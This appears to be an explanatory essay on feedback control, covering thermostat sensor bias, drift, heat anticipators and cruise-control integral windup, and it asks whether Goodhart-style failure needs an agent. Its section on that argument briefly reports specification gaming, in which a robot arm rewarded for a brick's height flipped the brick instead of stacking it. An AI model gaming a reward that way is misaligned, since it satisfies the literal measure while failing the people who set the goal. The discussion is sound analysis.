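# When a controller regulates the wrong variable: sensor errors, integral windup, and whether Goodhart-style failure needs an agent

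## What a feedback loop regulates

A thermostat is a simple feedback controller. It measures a temperature, compares it with a chosen value, and switches the heating on or off to reduce the difference. Suppose an installer mounts one beside a radiator. The radiator warms the air around the thermostat to 21 °C, the temperature the household chose, and the boiler switches off. The air at the other end of the room is still only 17 °C, even though every component is working as intended.

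A thermostat that reads too warm usually turns the heating off too early and leaves other rooms underheated, as T3's *This is the worst place to put your smart thermostat* describes. In *Tips for Selecting and Locating a Room Thermostat*, the UK trade body BEAMA advises mounting the device about 1.5 m up with air moving freely around it, and never directly above a radiator, a television or a computer. BEAMA also describes the opposite fault, in which cold air leaks through the wall into the back of the thermostat and lowers the reading, so the living space overheats. The US Department of Energy warns householders about "ghost readings". An American installation standard, NLR's *Specification History* (2020), states the requirement behind this advice, which is that the thermostat be placed where it "accurately reflects the temperature and humidity of the zone which it controls".

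Similar controllers hold the speed of cars and the level of liquid in industrial tanks. In each, the sensor reading can differ from the quantity people wanted held steady.

### The parts of the loop

Kennaway's *When causation does not imply correlation* (2015) defines a control system as any device that can keep some measurable property of its surroundings at or near a set value despite other influences on it. A thermostat controls room temperature as the weather changes, and cruise control maintains a car's speed through wind and hills. Mammals also regulate their deep body temperature.

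The working parts are easiest to follow in a house on a cold evening, and Control Guru's *Components of a Control Loop* lists them for just this case. The *process* is the thing under control, here the house and the air in it. *Disturbances* act on it from outside: heat escapes through the walls and windows, the sun goes down, it starts to rain. The air cools. A *sensor* responds to the change. In a digital thermostat this is a thermistor, a component whose electrical resistance varies with temperature, and in older models it is a coil of two metals that bends as it warms. The sensor sends a signal to the *controller*, which subtracts the reading from the *setpoint*, the value at which the controller tries to hold it. The difference is the *error*. With r for the setpoint and y for the reading,

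e = r − y.

If the setpoint is 21 °C and the reading has fallen to 20 °C, the error is +1 °C. The controller turns the error into an output, u, and an *actuator* turns the output into a physical effect. In a gas-heated house, the actuator is a valve that lets fuel through to the burner. The burner heats the house, the sensor measures the warmer air, the error shrinks, and the controller cuts back the fuel. Engineers call this negative feedback because the action opposes the error.

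The controller doesn't need information about why the house cooled. An open window and a cold front produce the same error and therefore the same correction. Much of the appeal of feedback is that nobody has to list the disturbances in advance, but it also means that everything the controller does depends on one number.

### Three rules for turning an error into an action

The crudest rule is *on-off control*, which most people have met in a room thermostat:

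u = uₘₐₓ if e > 0, and u = 0 if e < 0.

The heating runs at full power when the measured room temperature is too low and stops when it is too high. Designers usually leave a gap between the two switching points, so that the boiler comes on at 20.5 °C, for example, and goes off at 21.5 °C. The gap keeps the boiler from switching rapidly on and off around the setpoint, but it lets the temperature swing gently up and down across the band.

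*Proportional control* replaces the switch with a dial. The output grows with the error:

u = K·e + u₀.

Here K is the controller's gain, the amount of output per degree of error, and u₀ is the fixed base output that the controller delivers when the error is zero. In an invented example, each kilowatt of heating warms the room by 8 °C relative to the outdoors. When it is 5 °C outside, the room needs 2 kW to reach 21 °C, so the engineer sets u₀ to 2 kW and K to 1 kW per degree, and the error is zero. If the outdoor temperature then falls to −4 °C, a heater stuck at 2 kW would let the room fall to 12 °C. The proportional controller raises its output as the room cools, and the room settles at 20 °C, one degree below the target, with the heater at 3 kW.

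The controller has reduced a disturbance of 9 degrees to 1, but it can't remove the last degree because it supplies the extra kilowatt only in response to that error. The loop divides the disturbance by 1 + L, where L is the loop gain, the number of degrees of correction the loop produces per degree of error. Here L is 1 kW per degree times 8 degrees per kilowatt, or 8, so the loop divides the disturbance by 9. A higher gain would leave a smaller error, but a real room takes time to respond, and a controller that reacts strongly to outdated measurements overshoots. The chapter *PID Control* in Karl Johan Åström's textbook shows both effects in a simulation. With a loop gain of 1, the process got only halfway to its setpoint. Higher gains brought it closer but made the response oscillate more.

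*Integral control* removes the leftover error by adding up past error over time:

u(t) = kᵢ ∫₀ᵗ e(τ) dτ.

The constant kᵢ sets how fast the sum builds. Suppose the loop has settled, with a constant output and a constant error e₀. The integral term then grows by kᵢ·e₀ every second, so the output can't be constant unless e₀ is zero. In the cold room above, an integral term would keep raising the heating power while the reading stayed at 20 °C, and the power would settle at 3.125 kW, with the reading at 21 °C. Åström (2020), in *Feedback Fundamentals*, calls this "the magic of integral action" and notes that the proof holds for both linear and nonlinear systems, as long as the loop is stable.

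Designers usually combine the rules. A proportional term reacts at once, and an integral term slowly makes the correction an operator would otherwise make by repeatedly readjusting u₀ by hand, which is why early makers sold integral action as "automatic reset". Adding a third term, which responds to how fast the error is changing, gives the PID controller (proportional, integral, derivative). *PID Control* describes it as by far the most common control algorithm.

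### The variable people want and the variable the loop has

Integral action drives e to zero, and e is r − y. That expression and the three control rules all use the sensor reading y, not the actual temperature of the room.

Åström's textbook keeps the two apart by giving them different letters. In the chapter *Controller Design*, x is the real process variable and y is the sensor signal that carries information about it. They differ by a term n, the measurement noise:

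y = x + n.

The textbook then states the designer's aim in terms of x, which the controller should keep close to the setpoint despite disturbances, noise and imperfect knowledge of the process. But the controller acts on a reading, y. The quantity that people want held steady, x, is the *target variable*, and the reading, y, is the *measured variable*.

"Noise" suggests a rapid flicker that averages out, and for much of control design that is the n that matters. But the equation holds just as well when n is a lasting difference, or *bias*. For the thermostat beside the radiator, y is 21 °C, x is 17 °C and n is 4 °C. A stable loop with integral action brings y to the setpoint exactly and leaves x off by however much n dictates. (The radiator adds a complication of its own, since it warms the sensor most when it is hot, so that part of n depends on what the controller has just done.)

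In the radiator case the sensor is right, because the air around it is at 21 °C. Electropedia, the vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (the standards body for electrical engineering), has separate terms for the two places where a mismatch can arise. Its *final controlled variable* (2013) is the quantity that the control task is about, and it need not be part of the loop, whereas the "controlled variable" always is. The entry's example is a plant that has to hold the proportions of a mixture but can't measure them directly, so it controls the density instead. Electropedia's *feedback variable* (2013) is the signal that represents the controlled variable and returns to the element that makes the comparison. If the density meter reads wrong, the signal doesn't match the density. If an impurity changes the density, the proportions will be off even with a perfect meter.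 The thermostat beside the radiator is like the impurity case, and an aged thermistor is like the faulty meter. In both cases the measured variable doesn't match the target variable, and the controller, which receives only y, responds in the same way.

A proof that a controller works has to connect the sensor's reading to the quantity being controlled. *DesCert* (2022), a report on designing software for certification, uses a room thermostat as its example and remarks that it is "not as trivial as it might seem". The room's temperature must stay between a lower and an upper limit, but the software has only a reading of that temperature. *DesCert* therefore assumes that the actual temperature is within some margin ±ε of the reading and can change only a small amount before the next reading. Under these assumptions, a proof about the software is also a proof about the room. If ε is half a degree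 but the reading is off by four degrees, the proof is still valid, but the room can be too cold.

Some writers treat the measured variable as the one being controlled. In *An Introduction to Perceptual Control Theory*, Powers complains that very few people, control engineers included, understand what a control system controls. On Powers's view it controls a perception, because it can respond only to what it senses. This need not conflict with Åström's textbook account, which describes what the designer is trying to achieve, while Powers describes what the finished loop has to work with. When the sensor is accurate and well placed, the two descriptions refer to nearly the same thing.

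### An argument from thermostats

A badly placed thermostat is an installation fault, and the cure is to move it. The fault resembles a problem that other fields have named, in which people steer by a measure and lose the thing they were measuring. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces *Goodhart's law* to a 1975 remark by the economist Charles Goodhart. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) describes the law as an observation about monetary policy, where patterns in the data often stopped holding when the authorities tried to steer by them. In AI research, *specification gaming* is behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome" (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, *Specification gaming*, 2020). For example, a robot arm that was rewarded for the height of a Lego brick's underside flipped the brick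 over instead of stacking it.

Talk of gaming suggests a player, someone or something that pursues the measure and finds a way around its purpose. A thermostat seems a poor candidate for that role. Hence the following argument:

1. The loop holds its measured variable at the setpoint while the target variable, the thing people care about, goes wrong.
2. That is a Goodhart-style failure, or specification gaming.
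3. The loop is not an agent.
4. The loop does not represent its goal.
5. **Conclusion:** Therefore Goodhart-style failure, or specification gaming, needs neither agency nor a represented goal.

The argument offers a counterexample to the claim that such failures always need an agent, so one genuine case without an agent is enough, however rare or dull. The conclusion has two parts that can be accepted or rejected separately. Someone who thinks a thermostat does represent its goal, perhaps because it stores a setpoint, can still accept that Goodhart-style failure needs no agent. But both parts depend on the classification in premise 2. If the cold room is some other kind of failure, we can't conclude anything about Goodhart's law or gaming from the thermostat's lack of agency.

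Premise 2 uses two labels because the literature often doesn't distinguish them. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), for example, treats cases of specification gaming as manifestations of Goodhart's law. Even so, perhaps only one of the labels fits a thermostat, in which case the conclusion holds only for that one.

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) supports premise 3. It sets a minimum test for agenthood, which a thermostat fails because it keeps a setpoint but only compares the current temperature with it. Orseau and colleagues' *Agents and Devices* (2018) treats the thermostat as a borderline case, because "if temperature is below the command, start heating" describes a reactive device, "make sure the temperature is close to the command" describes an agent, and the two descriptions are about equally simple. Premise 4 draws on the control rules, which contain r and y but no term for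 the temperature of the room.

John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) make the most similar published argument in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*. They hold that what they call proxy failure, the divergence of a *proxy* (a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters) from the goal behind it, is a mechanistic process that requires no intentions or awareness. They find it in the brain's dopamine system and in peacocks' plumage. But on their account, something must reward or select "agents" according to the proxy, and the agents, which need not be conscious or even active, must have more than one way of producing the proxy. The argument from thermostats requires only a sensor, a valve and a fixed rule.

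## How a sensor's error becomes an error in the world

In the earlier example, the cold snap would have cooled the room by nine degrees without control, but the proportional controller limited the drop to one. That calculation assumed the thermostat read the room correctly. If we add the sensor's error n to the equations, we can calculate how much of it becomes an error in the room's temperature.

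### Two fractions that add up to one

Take a proportional controller that has settled, so that every quantity is constant. The engineer has chosen the base output u₀ to suit an ordinary day. Let d be the number of degrees by which today's weather would shift the room away from the setpoint if the heater stayed at u₀. In the cold snap, d was −9 °C. The controller adds L degrees of heating for each degree of measured error, so the room temperature is

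x = r + d + L·(r − y).

The reading is y = x + n. Putting that in and collecting the terms in x gives

(1 + L)·(x − r) = d − L·n,

and dividing by 1 + L gives

x − r = S·d − T·n, where S = 1/(1 + L) and T = L/(1 + L).

S is the *sensitivity function*, the fraction of a disturbance that remains after the loop has corrected for it. T is the *complementary sensitivity function*, the fraction of the sensor's error that the loop transfers to the room. The minus sign means that a sensor that reads too warm makes the room too cold. The two fractions have the same denominator, and their numerators add up to it, so

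S + T = 1.

No choice of gain gives both good tracking of the setpoint and low sensitivity to sensor errors. A lecture in MIT's course *16.06 Principles of Automatic Control* (2012) calls the two "mutually exclusive".

Tracking comes into it because T has a second role, which Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, point out: it is also the fraction of a setpoint change that the controlled quantity follows. Suppose the household turns the setpoint from r₀ to r₀ + Δr and nobody readjusts u₀. The same algebra then gives

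x = r₀ + T·(Δr − n) + S·d.

The setpoint change Δr and the sensor error n affect the loop only through their difference, Δr − n. A sensor that reads three degrees too warm therefore has exactly the same effect on the room as turning the thermostat down three degrees. A loop that responds closely to changes in the setpoint must respond just as closely to the sensor's error.

The reading behaves quite differently. Adding n to both sides of the equation for x − r gives

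y − r = S·(d + n).

The sensor's error disturbs the reading just as the weather does, and the loop suppresses both effects by the same factor. But when the sensor reads too high, the loop can lower the reading only by cooling the room.

### A sensor that reads three degrees too warm

Let n be +3 °C. With a loop gain of 4, T is 0.8 and the room settles 2.4 °C below the setpoint. With a gain of 19, T is 0.95 and the room settles 2.85 °C below the setpoint. The table compares these errors with the effect of the cold snap on a loop with an accurate sensor. With a gain of zero, the heater stays at u₀ whatever the thermostat reads.

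| Loop gain L | S | T | Room error from the +3 °C bias | Reading minus setpoint, from the same bias | Room error from the 9 °C cold snap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | +3.00 °C | −9.00 °C |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.80 | −2.40 °C | +0.60 °C | −1.80 °C |
| 19 | 0.05 | 0.95 | −2.85 °C | +0.15 °C | −0.45 °C |
| With integral action | 0 | 1 | −3.00 °C | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, integral action holds y at r, so the room's temperature is off by the full three degrees. It also makes the loop's gain for a constant signal infinite, so S is 0 and T is 1.

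Each step down the table improves the control of the reading but passes on more of the sensor's error. The household may still be better off with a strong controller. On the day of the cold snap, the errors from the weather and the sensor add up to leave the room 3 + 6·S degrees too cold, which is nine degrees with no feedback and three with integral action. On a mild day that would cool an uncorrected room by only one degree, the room is 3 − 2·S degrees too cold, so integral action increases the error from one degree to three. Integral action replaces the error due to the weather with the sensor's error, which helps only when the sensor's error is smaller.

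Engineers accept the exchange because good sensors are usually easier to get than predictable weather or perfect boilers. Feedback makes a loop tolerant of faults in almost every part except the sensor. Stanford University's *Feedback control systems* states that a small percentage change in the process's gain changes the closed loop's response by only S times that percentage. If a boiler loses 10 percent of its power in a loop with a gain of 19, the room's response to the setpoint changes by about half a percent. For the sensor, the multiplier is T, so a 10 percent scale error changes the same response by about 9.5 percent. The lecture notes *Feedback systems and their effects* conclude that a designer who raises the loop gain should also choose a robust and stable sensor.

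### Why smoothing the signal does not help

The algebra so far has dealt only with constant quantities. In a real loop, L depends on how fast a signal varies, because a heater and a room respond fully to a slow change and hardly at all to a quick one. S and T therefore vary with frequency too, although they still add up to one at each frequency. (Away from zero frequency they are complex numbers, which carry a delay as well as a size.)

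Dahleh and colleagues explain that designers usually make the loop gain large for slow signals and small for fast ones. The loop then corrects for weather, hills and changes of setpoint, which are mostly slow, and responds little to measurement noise, which is mostly fast. They add that a designer rarely needs to make S and T small in the same frequency range, which is right when the noise is fast.

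Unlike high-frequency noise, a sensor bias hardly varies, so it falls among the slow signals, for which the designer has deliberately made the complementary sensitivity T close to one. Frank (2018), in *Control Theory Tutorial*, plots the response of a PID loop to sensor errors of different frequencies. The loop rejects high-frequency noise, but a low-frequency bias feeds back into the system and moves the true output away from the setpoint.

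A filter can't remove this constant error either. *Controller Design* works out the equations for a loop that filters its measurements, using the example of a standard filter that averages out rapid fluctuations. That filter has a gain of exactly one for a constant signal, so the thermostat's filtered reading is steadier than the raw one but still three degrees too high.

### Drift

A sensor bias that appears suddenly leaves a spike in the record. If the sensor starts reading three degrees too high at noon, the reading jumps from 21 °C to 24 °C. The controller then cuts the heat, and by evening the reading is back at 21 °C while the room has cooled to 18 °C.

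When the bias grows slowly, the measured error does not spike. Suppose a sensor's reading creeps upward by 0.2 °C a year in a loop with integral action. The measured error is not quite zero, because the controller always corrects slightly late. For a steady ramp, the equations in *16.06 Principles of Automatic Control* give a constant error equal to the ramp's rate divided by a number that expresses how quickly the integral term acts. If the loop corrects errors at a rate of about one part per hour, the error is roughly 0.00002 °C, which is too small for any household thermostat to display. After ten years the room is two degrees too cold, but an alarm set to sound when the reading strays half a degree from the setpoint will not have sounded.

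If a thermometer that controls nothing drifts upward in a room at a steady temperature, its reading rises, and someone may eventually notice. If the same thermometer controls the heating, its reading stays at 21°C while the room cools. The drift is the same size in both cases, but feedback turns the error in the reading into an error in the room's temperature. The same reasoning applies to a gauge that controls the water level in a tank or in a reservoir such as Taum Sauk in Missouri, where the gauges came to read too low.

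Drift has been studied closely in the thermistors used in digital thermostats, because hospitals also depend on these sensors. In *An Investigation of the Stability of Thermistors*, Wood, Mangum and colleagues (1978) kept 405 thermistors in oil baths at 0, 30 and 60 °C for 550 to 770 days and repeatedly measured their resistance. Half the types they tested were tiny beads sealed in glass, and the others were pressed discs with soldered leads. The beads hardly changed. In the 30 °C bath, the nearest to room temperature, the discs drifted by a median of about 0.006 to 0.012 °C per 100 days, depending on their resistance, or 0.02 to 0.04 °C a year.

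The discs' readings drifted too low. Wood and colleagues suggest that silver from the contacts migrated into the solder and raised the electrical resistance. These thermistors have a higher resistance when cold, so the extra resistance produces a low temperature reading, and a heating controller would overheat the room. Heat made the drift faster and less regular. In the 60 °C bath, one group of discs had a median drift of 0.32 °C per 100 days, more than a degree a year. Thermistors of the same type from the same manufacturer tended to drift at similar rates, so two of them side by side could agree closely and both be wrong.

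Later figures for thermistor drift vary widely. According to the international measurement bureau BIPM, some thermistors now drift by no more than a few ten-thousandths of a degree per year between 20 and 60 °C. Training slides from the components distributor DigiKey (2017) give 0.02 °C a year for a hermetically sealed thermistor and 0.2 °C for one coated in epoxy. DigiKey's figures are a supplier's round numbers, not measurements of installed thermostats. If the drift continued in one direction, the epoxy-coated thermistor would take 15 years to drift the three degrees in the worked example, and the sealed one would take 150.

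### Where the thermostat hangs

A badly placed sensor can have a bias of about that size from the day it is installed. *Temperature Sensing Optimization for Home Thermostat Retrofit* (Seri, Arnesano and colleagues, 2021) measured such a bias in a second-floor flat in Jesi, Italy. The flat had one boiler, six radiators and one thermostat, which hung in the kitchen. In the second half of December, the researchers put accurate sensors in the kitchen, the living room and both bedrooms.

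On a typical morning the heating came on at seven with the thermostat set to 20 °C. By about eight the kitchen had reached the setpoint and the boiler stopped. It stayed off until the programme ended at nine, because the thermostat would not restart it until the kitchen had cooled by one degree, and the other rooms stayed about 2 °C colder than the kitchen. Over the whole campaign the kitchen averaged 19.7 °C, while the average for the four rooms, weighted by floor area, was 18.2 °C. If that weighted average is the target variable, the kitchen thermostat had a bias of 1.5 °C, give or take 0.4 °C. For someone asleep in the second bedroom, which averaged 17.7 °C, the bias was 2 °C.

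The researchers built a computer model of the flat, adjusted it until the differences between its rooms matched the measured ones, and used it to test remedies. With the thermostat in the kitchen at 20 °C, the simulated rooms were outside the comfort limits for 35 percent of the hours when people were at home. Turning the thermostat up worked, but only at 24 °C, which overheated the kitchen and brought the year's gas consumption to 852 cubic metres. Moving the thermostat to the second bedroom and setting it to 21 °C gave nearly the same comfort and used 745 cubic metres, about 13 percent less.

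The uncomfortable flat used the least fuel, about 530 cubic metres in the simulation and 490 on the actual bills. A sensor that reads too warm reduces fuel use, so the household would not have noticed a fault from its bills.

These results come from one flat, and the comparison of remedies rests on a simulation, but temperatures also differ between rooms in other homes. *Unmasking the Role of Remote Sensors in Comfort, Energy and Demand Response* (2024) examined houses with sensors in several rooms. When the controller used the average of the sensors, the warmest and coldest rooms typically differed from that average by about +1.4 °C and −1.7 °C. Averaging gives a better estimate of the temperature of the house, but it still reads too high for the person in the coldest room.

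Within a single room, a sensor's position may affect energy use more than comfort. Kandzia, Felsmann and colleagues at the Technical University of Dresden simulated a two-person office with five sensor positions, three kinds of ventilation, and heating or cooling through either a wall or the ceiling. Every sensor position met the strictest category of the comfort standard they used. But in one case, which combined a cooled wall with fresh air supplied near the floor, the energy needed for a day differed by more than 20 percent between positions.

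For a household, then, the thermostat's location is usually a bigger concern than sensor drift. At the rates Wood and colleagues found for disc thermistors at 30 °C, a thermistor would take almost forty years to drift by as much as the Italian kitchen's temperature differed from the flat's average.

### When the heater warms the sensor

So far n has been independent of what the controller does, which is roughly true of an ageing thermistor. But the error of the thermostat beside the radiator depends on the controller, because the radiator warms the sensor only when the heating is on. Powerhouse Dynamics, which sells monitoring equipment, shows a similar pattern from a thermostat mounted too close to a supply duct: the reported temperature jumps whenever the heating and cooling unit runs.

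The simplest model makes the bias proportional to the heater's output:

y = x + a·u.

Here u is the heater power as a fraction of its maximum, and a is the number of degrees by which the heater warms the sensor, over and above the room, at full power. The room itself settles at

x = T_out + k·u,

where T_out is the outdoor temperature and k is the number of degrees by which the heater can raise the room above it. Let k be 25 °C and a be 5 °C. With a setpoint of 21 °C, the heater is just large enough for a day at −4 °C.

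Integral action brings y to r. Adding the two equations gives r = T_out + (k + a)·u, so the heater settles at

u = (r − T_out)/(k + a),

and the room falls short of the setpoint by

r − x = a·u = a·(r − T_out)/(k + a).

With these numbers, the shortfall is one sixth of the difference between the setpoint and the outdoor temperature. When it is 11 °C outside, the heater runs at a third of its power and the room is 1.7 °C too cold. When it is −4 °C outside, the heater runs at 83 percent and the room is 4.2 °C too cold. The sensor reads 21 °C on both days. On the colder day, the heater has enough spare power to bring the room to 21 °C, but the controller has no measured error to act on.

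This bias is harder to correct than a constant one because it grows as the heater works harder. A household can permanently cancel a constant bias of +3 °C by setting the thermostat to 24 °C, but here the right correction changes with the weather. On the 11 °C day, a setpoint of 23 °C brings the room to 21 °C. At the same setpoint, the room will be at 18.5 °C when the temperature outside falls to −4 °C, and the household will have to raise the setpoint to 26 °C to bring the room back to 21 °C.

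The formula also shows that the bias undoes much of the benefit of integral action. The shortfall is (r − T_out)/(1 + k/a), the same as a purely proportional controller would leave with a perfect sensor, a loop gain of k/a and no base output. In the example, k/a is 5. The integral term brings the reading exactly to the setpoint, but the room temperature still shifts by a sixth of any change in the outdoor temperature. Tuning the controller can't reduce this effect, because k and a don't depend on the controller. The installer can reduce a by moving the thermostat away from the radiator.

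When the control action itself biases the sensor, the relation between the reading and the room's temperature changes with the controller's output. Whether that makes the cold room a Goodhart effect depends on how one defines the term.

### A bias built in on purpose

For decades, manufacturers deliberately created this bias to solve a timing problem. They put a small heater, called a *heat anticipator*, inside the thermostat.

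The two-metal coil that works the switch in an older thermostat takes time to reach the temperature of the air. The National Bureau of Standards' *Low-Voltage Room Thermostat Performance* (1983) reports time constants of 15 to 22 minutes for four commercial models tested in the laboratory. A time constant is the time a sensor takes to cover about 63 percent of the gap after a sudden change in air temperature. If the air warms steadily by 3.3 °C an hour, a coil with a time constant of 15 minutes lags about 0.8 °C behind it. By the time the coil is warm enough to switch the heating off, the room is warmer than intended. The coil also lags as the room cools, so the heating comes on late.

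The Bureau's equations imply that the room temperature would swing over a range of about 2.3 °C if the first of the four thermostats had its anticipator disabled and the air warmed and cooled at that rate. With the anticipator working, the measured swing was 0.3 °C.

The anticipator is a resistor next to the coil. Honeywell's installation manual, *T874 Multistage Thermostats and Q674 Subbases*, describes how it works in a heating system. When the thermostat calls for heat, current through the resistor warms the coil slightly faster than the room warms. The coil reaches its switching point early, so the furnace stops before the room overshoots. The resistor and coil then cool, and the switch soon closes again. In the Bureau's test at half load, the first thermostat switched every five minutes. These short bursts of heat kept the air much steadier than fewer, longer ones would have.

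In cold weather the furnace runs for a larger part of each hour, so the resistor is on for longer and keeps the coil, on average, further above room temperature. The switch still operates at the same coil temperature, so the room settles at a lower temperature as the heating load rises. Engineers call this fall *droop*. The American manufacturers' test standard measures it as how far the temperature at which the heating comes on falls as the furnace goes from running 20 percent of the time to 80 percent.

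This is the equation y = x + a·u again, with u as the fraction of time that the furnace runs and a as the number of degrees by which the resistor warms the coil if it stays on. An on-off thermostat has no integral term, but it holds the temperature of the coil within a narrow band, which for this purpose comes to the same thing. When u rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the room should fall by 0.6·a. The National Bureau of Standards measured both a and the droop, so its results allow a direct check:

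| Thermostat | Warming of the coil by the anticipator, a | Predicted droop, 0.6·a | Measured droop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 °C | 1.7 °C | 1.4 °C |
| 2 | 3.1 °C | 1.8 °C | 1.8 °C |
| 3 | 3.9 °C | 2.3 °C | 2.4 °C |
| 4 | 4.2 °C | 2.5 °C | 2.7 °C |

The prediction is within 0.3 °C for all four thermostats. Those whose anticipators warmed the coil most also had the most droop. The tests took place in a small chamber where the experimenters set the rates of warming and cooling, so the results don't depend on any particular house.

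The designer of an anticipator thus accepts a room that is steadily too cool in cold weather to avoid one that is alternately too warm and too cool. In mild weather the droop is small and most people would never notice it. Honeywell warns that it can be significant at full load, when the resistor never switches off, and offers an outdoor temperature sensor to reduce it in heat-pump systems. Measuring the outdoor temperature helps because, in the model, the droop is a fixed fraction, a/(k + a), of the difference between the setpoint and the temperature outside, so a thermostat that has T_out can raise its switching point to match. An engineer who built in the bias knows a, or can measure it as the Bureau did, but a household whose thermostat hangs beside a radiator doesn't know its value.

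## Cruise control and integral windup

A car's cruise control has the same parts as the thermostat loop, with a throttle in place of the gas valve. It can hold the wrong speed if its measurement is wrong. Even with an accurate measurement, it can overshoot the set speed after a period when the engine could not deliver the commanded power.

### Wheel rotation in place of road speed

A car usually measures its speed by how fast its wheels turn. Converting revolutions into speed requires a figure for the tyre's radius, which the manufacturer has to fix in advance even though the actual radius varies. The United Nations regulation on speedometers calls the relation between revolutions or pulses per minute and displayed speed the speedometer's "technical constant".

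Let ω be the rate at which the wheel turns, R₀ the radius built into the instrument and R the actual rolling radius. The measured speed is y = ω·R₀ and the true speed is x = ω·R, so

x = y·(R/R₀).

Suppose R is 3 percent smaller than R₀ and the driver sets the cruise control to 100 km/h. Integral action brings the reading to exactly 100 km/h, but the car travels at 97 km/h. With tyres 3 percent too large, it travels at 103 km/h. A speedometer that uses the same wheel signal shows 100 km/h in both cases, so the driver can't see the fault on the dashboard.

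This bias is proportional to speed. At a reading of 50 km/h, the car with small tyres would be travelling at 48.5 km/h. The bias is easier to correct than that of a thermostat warmed by its own radiator, because dividing every speed setting by 0.97 cancels it on any road and in any weather.

Ordinary tyre wear causes an error smaller than 3 percent. Johnson, Surae and Watson (2016), in *Are New Tyres Faster Than Old Tyres?*, calculated the effect for a common low-profile tyre whose tread wears from 7 mm to the British legal minimum of 1.6 mm. Its circumference shrinks from 1.997 m to 1.963 m, so the car travels 1.7 percent slower at the same speedometer reading. A 3 percent change in that tyre's radius would be 9.5 mm, which is more than the depth of the tread, so a different tyre size is a more likely cause.

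A measurement that doesn't depend on the tyre reveals the error. *An Indirect Tire Health Monitoring System Using On-board Motion Sensors* (2017) proposes estimating each tyre's effective rolling radius by combining the wheel-speed signal with GPS and other motion sensors, then using the estimate to judge tyre wear.

### A hill that saturates the throttle

An actuator is *saturated* when it reaches its limit, as a throttle does when it is fully open. Commands beyond that limit don't change what the engine does, so the feedback loop is broken until the command comes back within range. Meanwhile, the error is usually not zero, and a controller with integral action keeps adding it up, a build-up called *integral windup*.

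Åström and Murray (2020), in *Feedback Systems*, simulate integral windup in a car whose cruise control is set to 20 m/s, or 72 km/h. A companion notebook by Murray and Åström (2019), *Cruise control*, gives the parameters. The car weighs 1,600 kg and is in fourth gear. Its throttle opening runs from 0 to 1, and the car needs 0.17 on a level road. The proportional gain is 0.5 and the integral gain is 0.1, so a car that is 1 m/s too slow gets an extra 0.5 of throttle at once and another 0.1 for every second the shortfall lasts.

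The road starts to climb five seconds into the run. On a 4° slope, the throttle opens almost fully, the speed drops by less than 1 m/s, and the car recovers its set speed after 20 s. On a 6° slope, the throttle saturates. The model's equations give a driving force of about 2,110 N at full throttle, and the car needs about 2,000 N to hold 20 m/s on that slope. That leaves little force to accelerate the car, so it regains speed slowly, and the integral term grows the whole time.

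At 25 s the car is back at 20 m/s and the error is zero. But a rough calculation from the gains gives a throttle command of about 1.25 from the accumulated error, so the throttle stays fully open and the car accelerates past its set speed. The integral term shrinks only while the car is going too fast, and the speed settles at 40 s.

In this simulation the car is still climbing when it overshoots. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analysis of Nonlinear Systems* (2010) describes a similar car, with a set speed of 25 m/s, on a hill that ends after 20 s. The throttle saturates on a 4.85° slope but not on a 4° one. On the steeper slope, the integral built up during the climb then delays the return to normal control.

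Windup also occurs in systems other than cars. According to *PID Control*, large setpoint changes and equipment faults can also cause it. *Constraint-Aware Discrete-Time PID Gain Optimization for Robotic Joint Control Under Actuator Saturation* (2026) calls it "a routine operating condition" in robotics, where big steps and sudden loads are common.

### The 120 metres

A longer hill makes the effect much larger. Suppose the same car climbs for 60 s at full throttle but can only hold 18 m/s, 2 m/s below its set speed. It falls 120 m behind where it would have been at the set speed. The integral of the error is also 120 m, because a speed error added up over time is a distance.

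The road then levels out. Let I₀ be the value of the integral term before the hill. The controller's command is

u = kₚ·e + I₀ + kᵢ ∫ e dt,

with the integral running from the foot of the hill. Before the hill the car was in a steady state, with e = 0 and u = I₀. Once it has settled again at the same speed on the same kind of road, e is zero and the car needs the same throttle as before, so u is I₀ again. That is possible only if

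∫ e dt = 0

over the whole episode. The hill contributed +120 m, so the rest of the drive has to contribute −120 m. The car makes up the entire distance by going too fast, for example at 22 m/s for 60 s or at 24 m/s for 30 s. If it dips below 20 m/s again before settling, it has to make up that distance too. The result doesn't depend on the gains, but it does assume that nothing resets the integral and that the driver doesn't brake, which normally switches cruise control off.

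Since the error is the set speed minus the actual speed, an integral of zero means the car averaged exactly 20 m/s over the episode. The loop was designed to hold speed but in effect held average speed. In *Cruise control, PID and integral wind-up*, a thread on an electronics forum, Circlotron (2019) described the overspeed as the car getting back to its "rightful" position on the road. Another contributor objected that a cruise control has information only about speed, not position. Its sensor does measure only speed, but the integral term works as a record of lost distance. A driver who only wanted to arrive on time might welcome the catching up, but one who chose 20 m/s because of a speed limit would not.

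The same contributor to Circlotron's thread made a better objection, that a car can run fast after a crest without any windup. The zero-integral result also holds for hills that never saturate the throttle, but the accumulated error is smaller. On a hill the engine can manage, the integral term stops growing once it supplies the throttle the climb needs. With an integral gain of 0.1, raising the throttle from 0.17 to 1 takes 8.3 m of accumulated error, so the car can't settle into a climb more than 8.3 m behind. The other 112 m in the example are windup, which raises the command without opening the throttle any further.

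By the end of that minute, the integral term alone commands about twelve times full throttle. With the textbook model's figures, the throttle would stay fully open after the crest until the car reached roughly 31 m/s (112 km/h), even though the cruise control was set to 72 km/h.

### Stopping the build-up

Some of the earliest integral controllers couldn't wind up in this way. As *PID Control* explains, a motor drove the valve directly and the valve's position was itself the integral, so integration stopped when the valve reached its limit. Windup became a problem for controllers that stored the integral separately from the actuator. Makers of analog controllers found remedies, often kept as trade secrets, and engineers rediscovered the problem when they moved control to computers.

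The simplest remedy is *clamping*, or conditional integration, in which the controller stops adding up error while the actuator is saturated. In a crude version, an integral term that is already large can hold the actuator at its limit, where the clamp keeps the integral from coming down. A better rule stops integration only when the error would push the command further beyond the limit. With the throttle fully open, the controller stops integrating while the car is too slow but resumes as soon as it is too fast.

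*Back-calculation* instead corrects the integral term continuously. *Optimal PID and Antiwindup Control Design as a Reinforcement Learning Problem* (2020) describes it as one of the earliest methods and credits it to a 1967 paper by Fertik and Ross. If I is the integral term,

dI/dt = kᵢ·e + k_aw·(u_applied − u_commanded).

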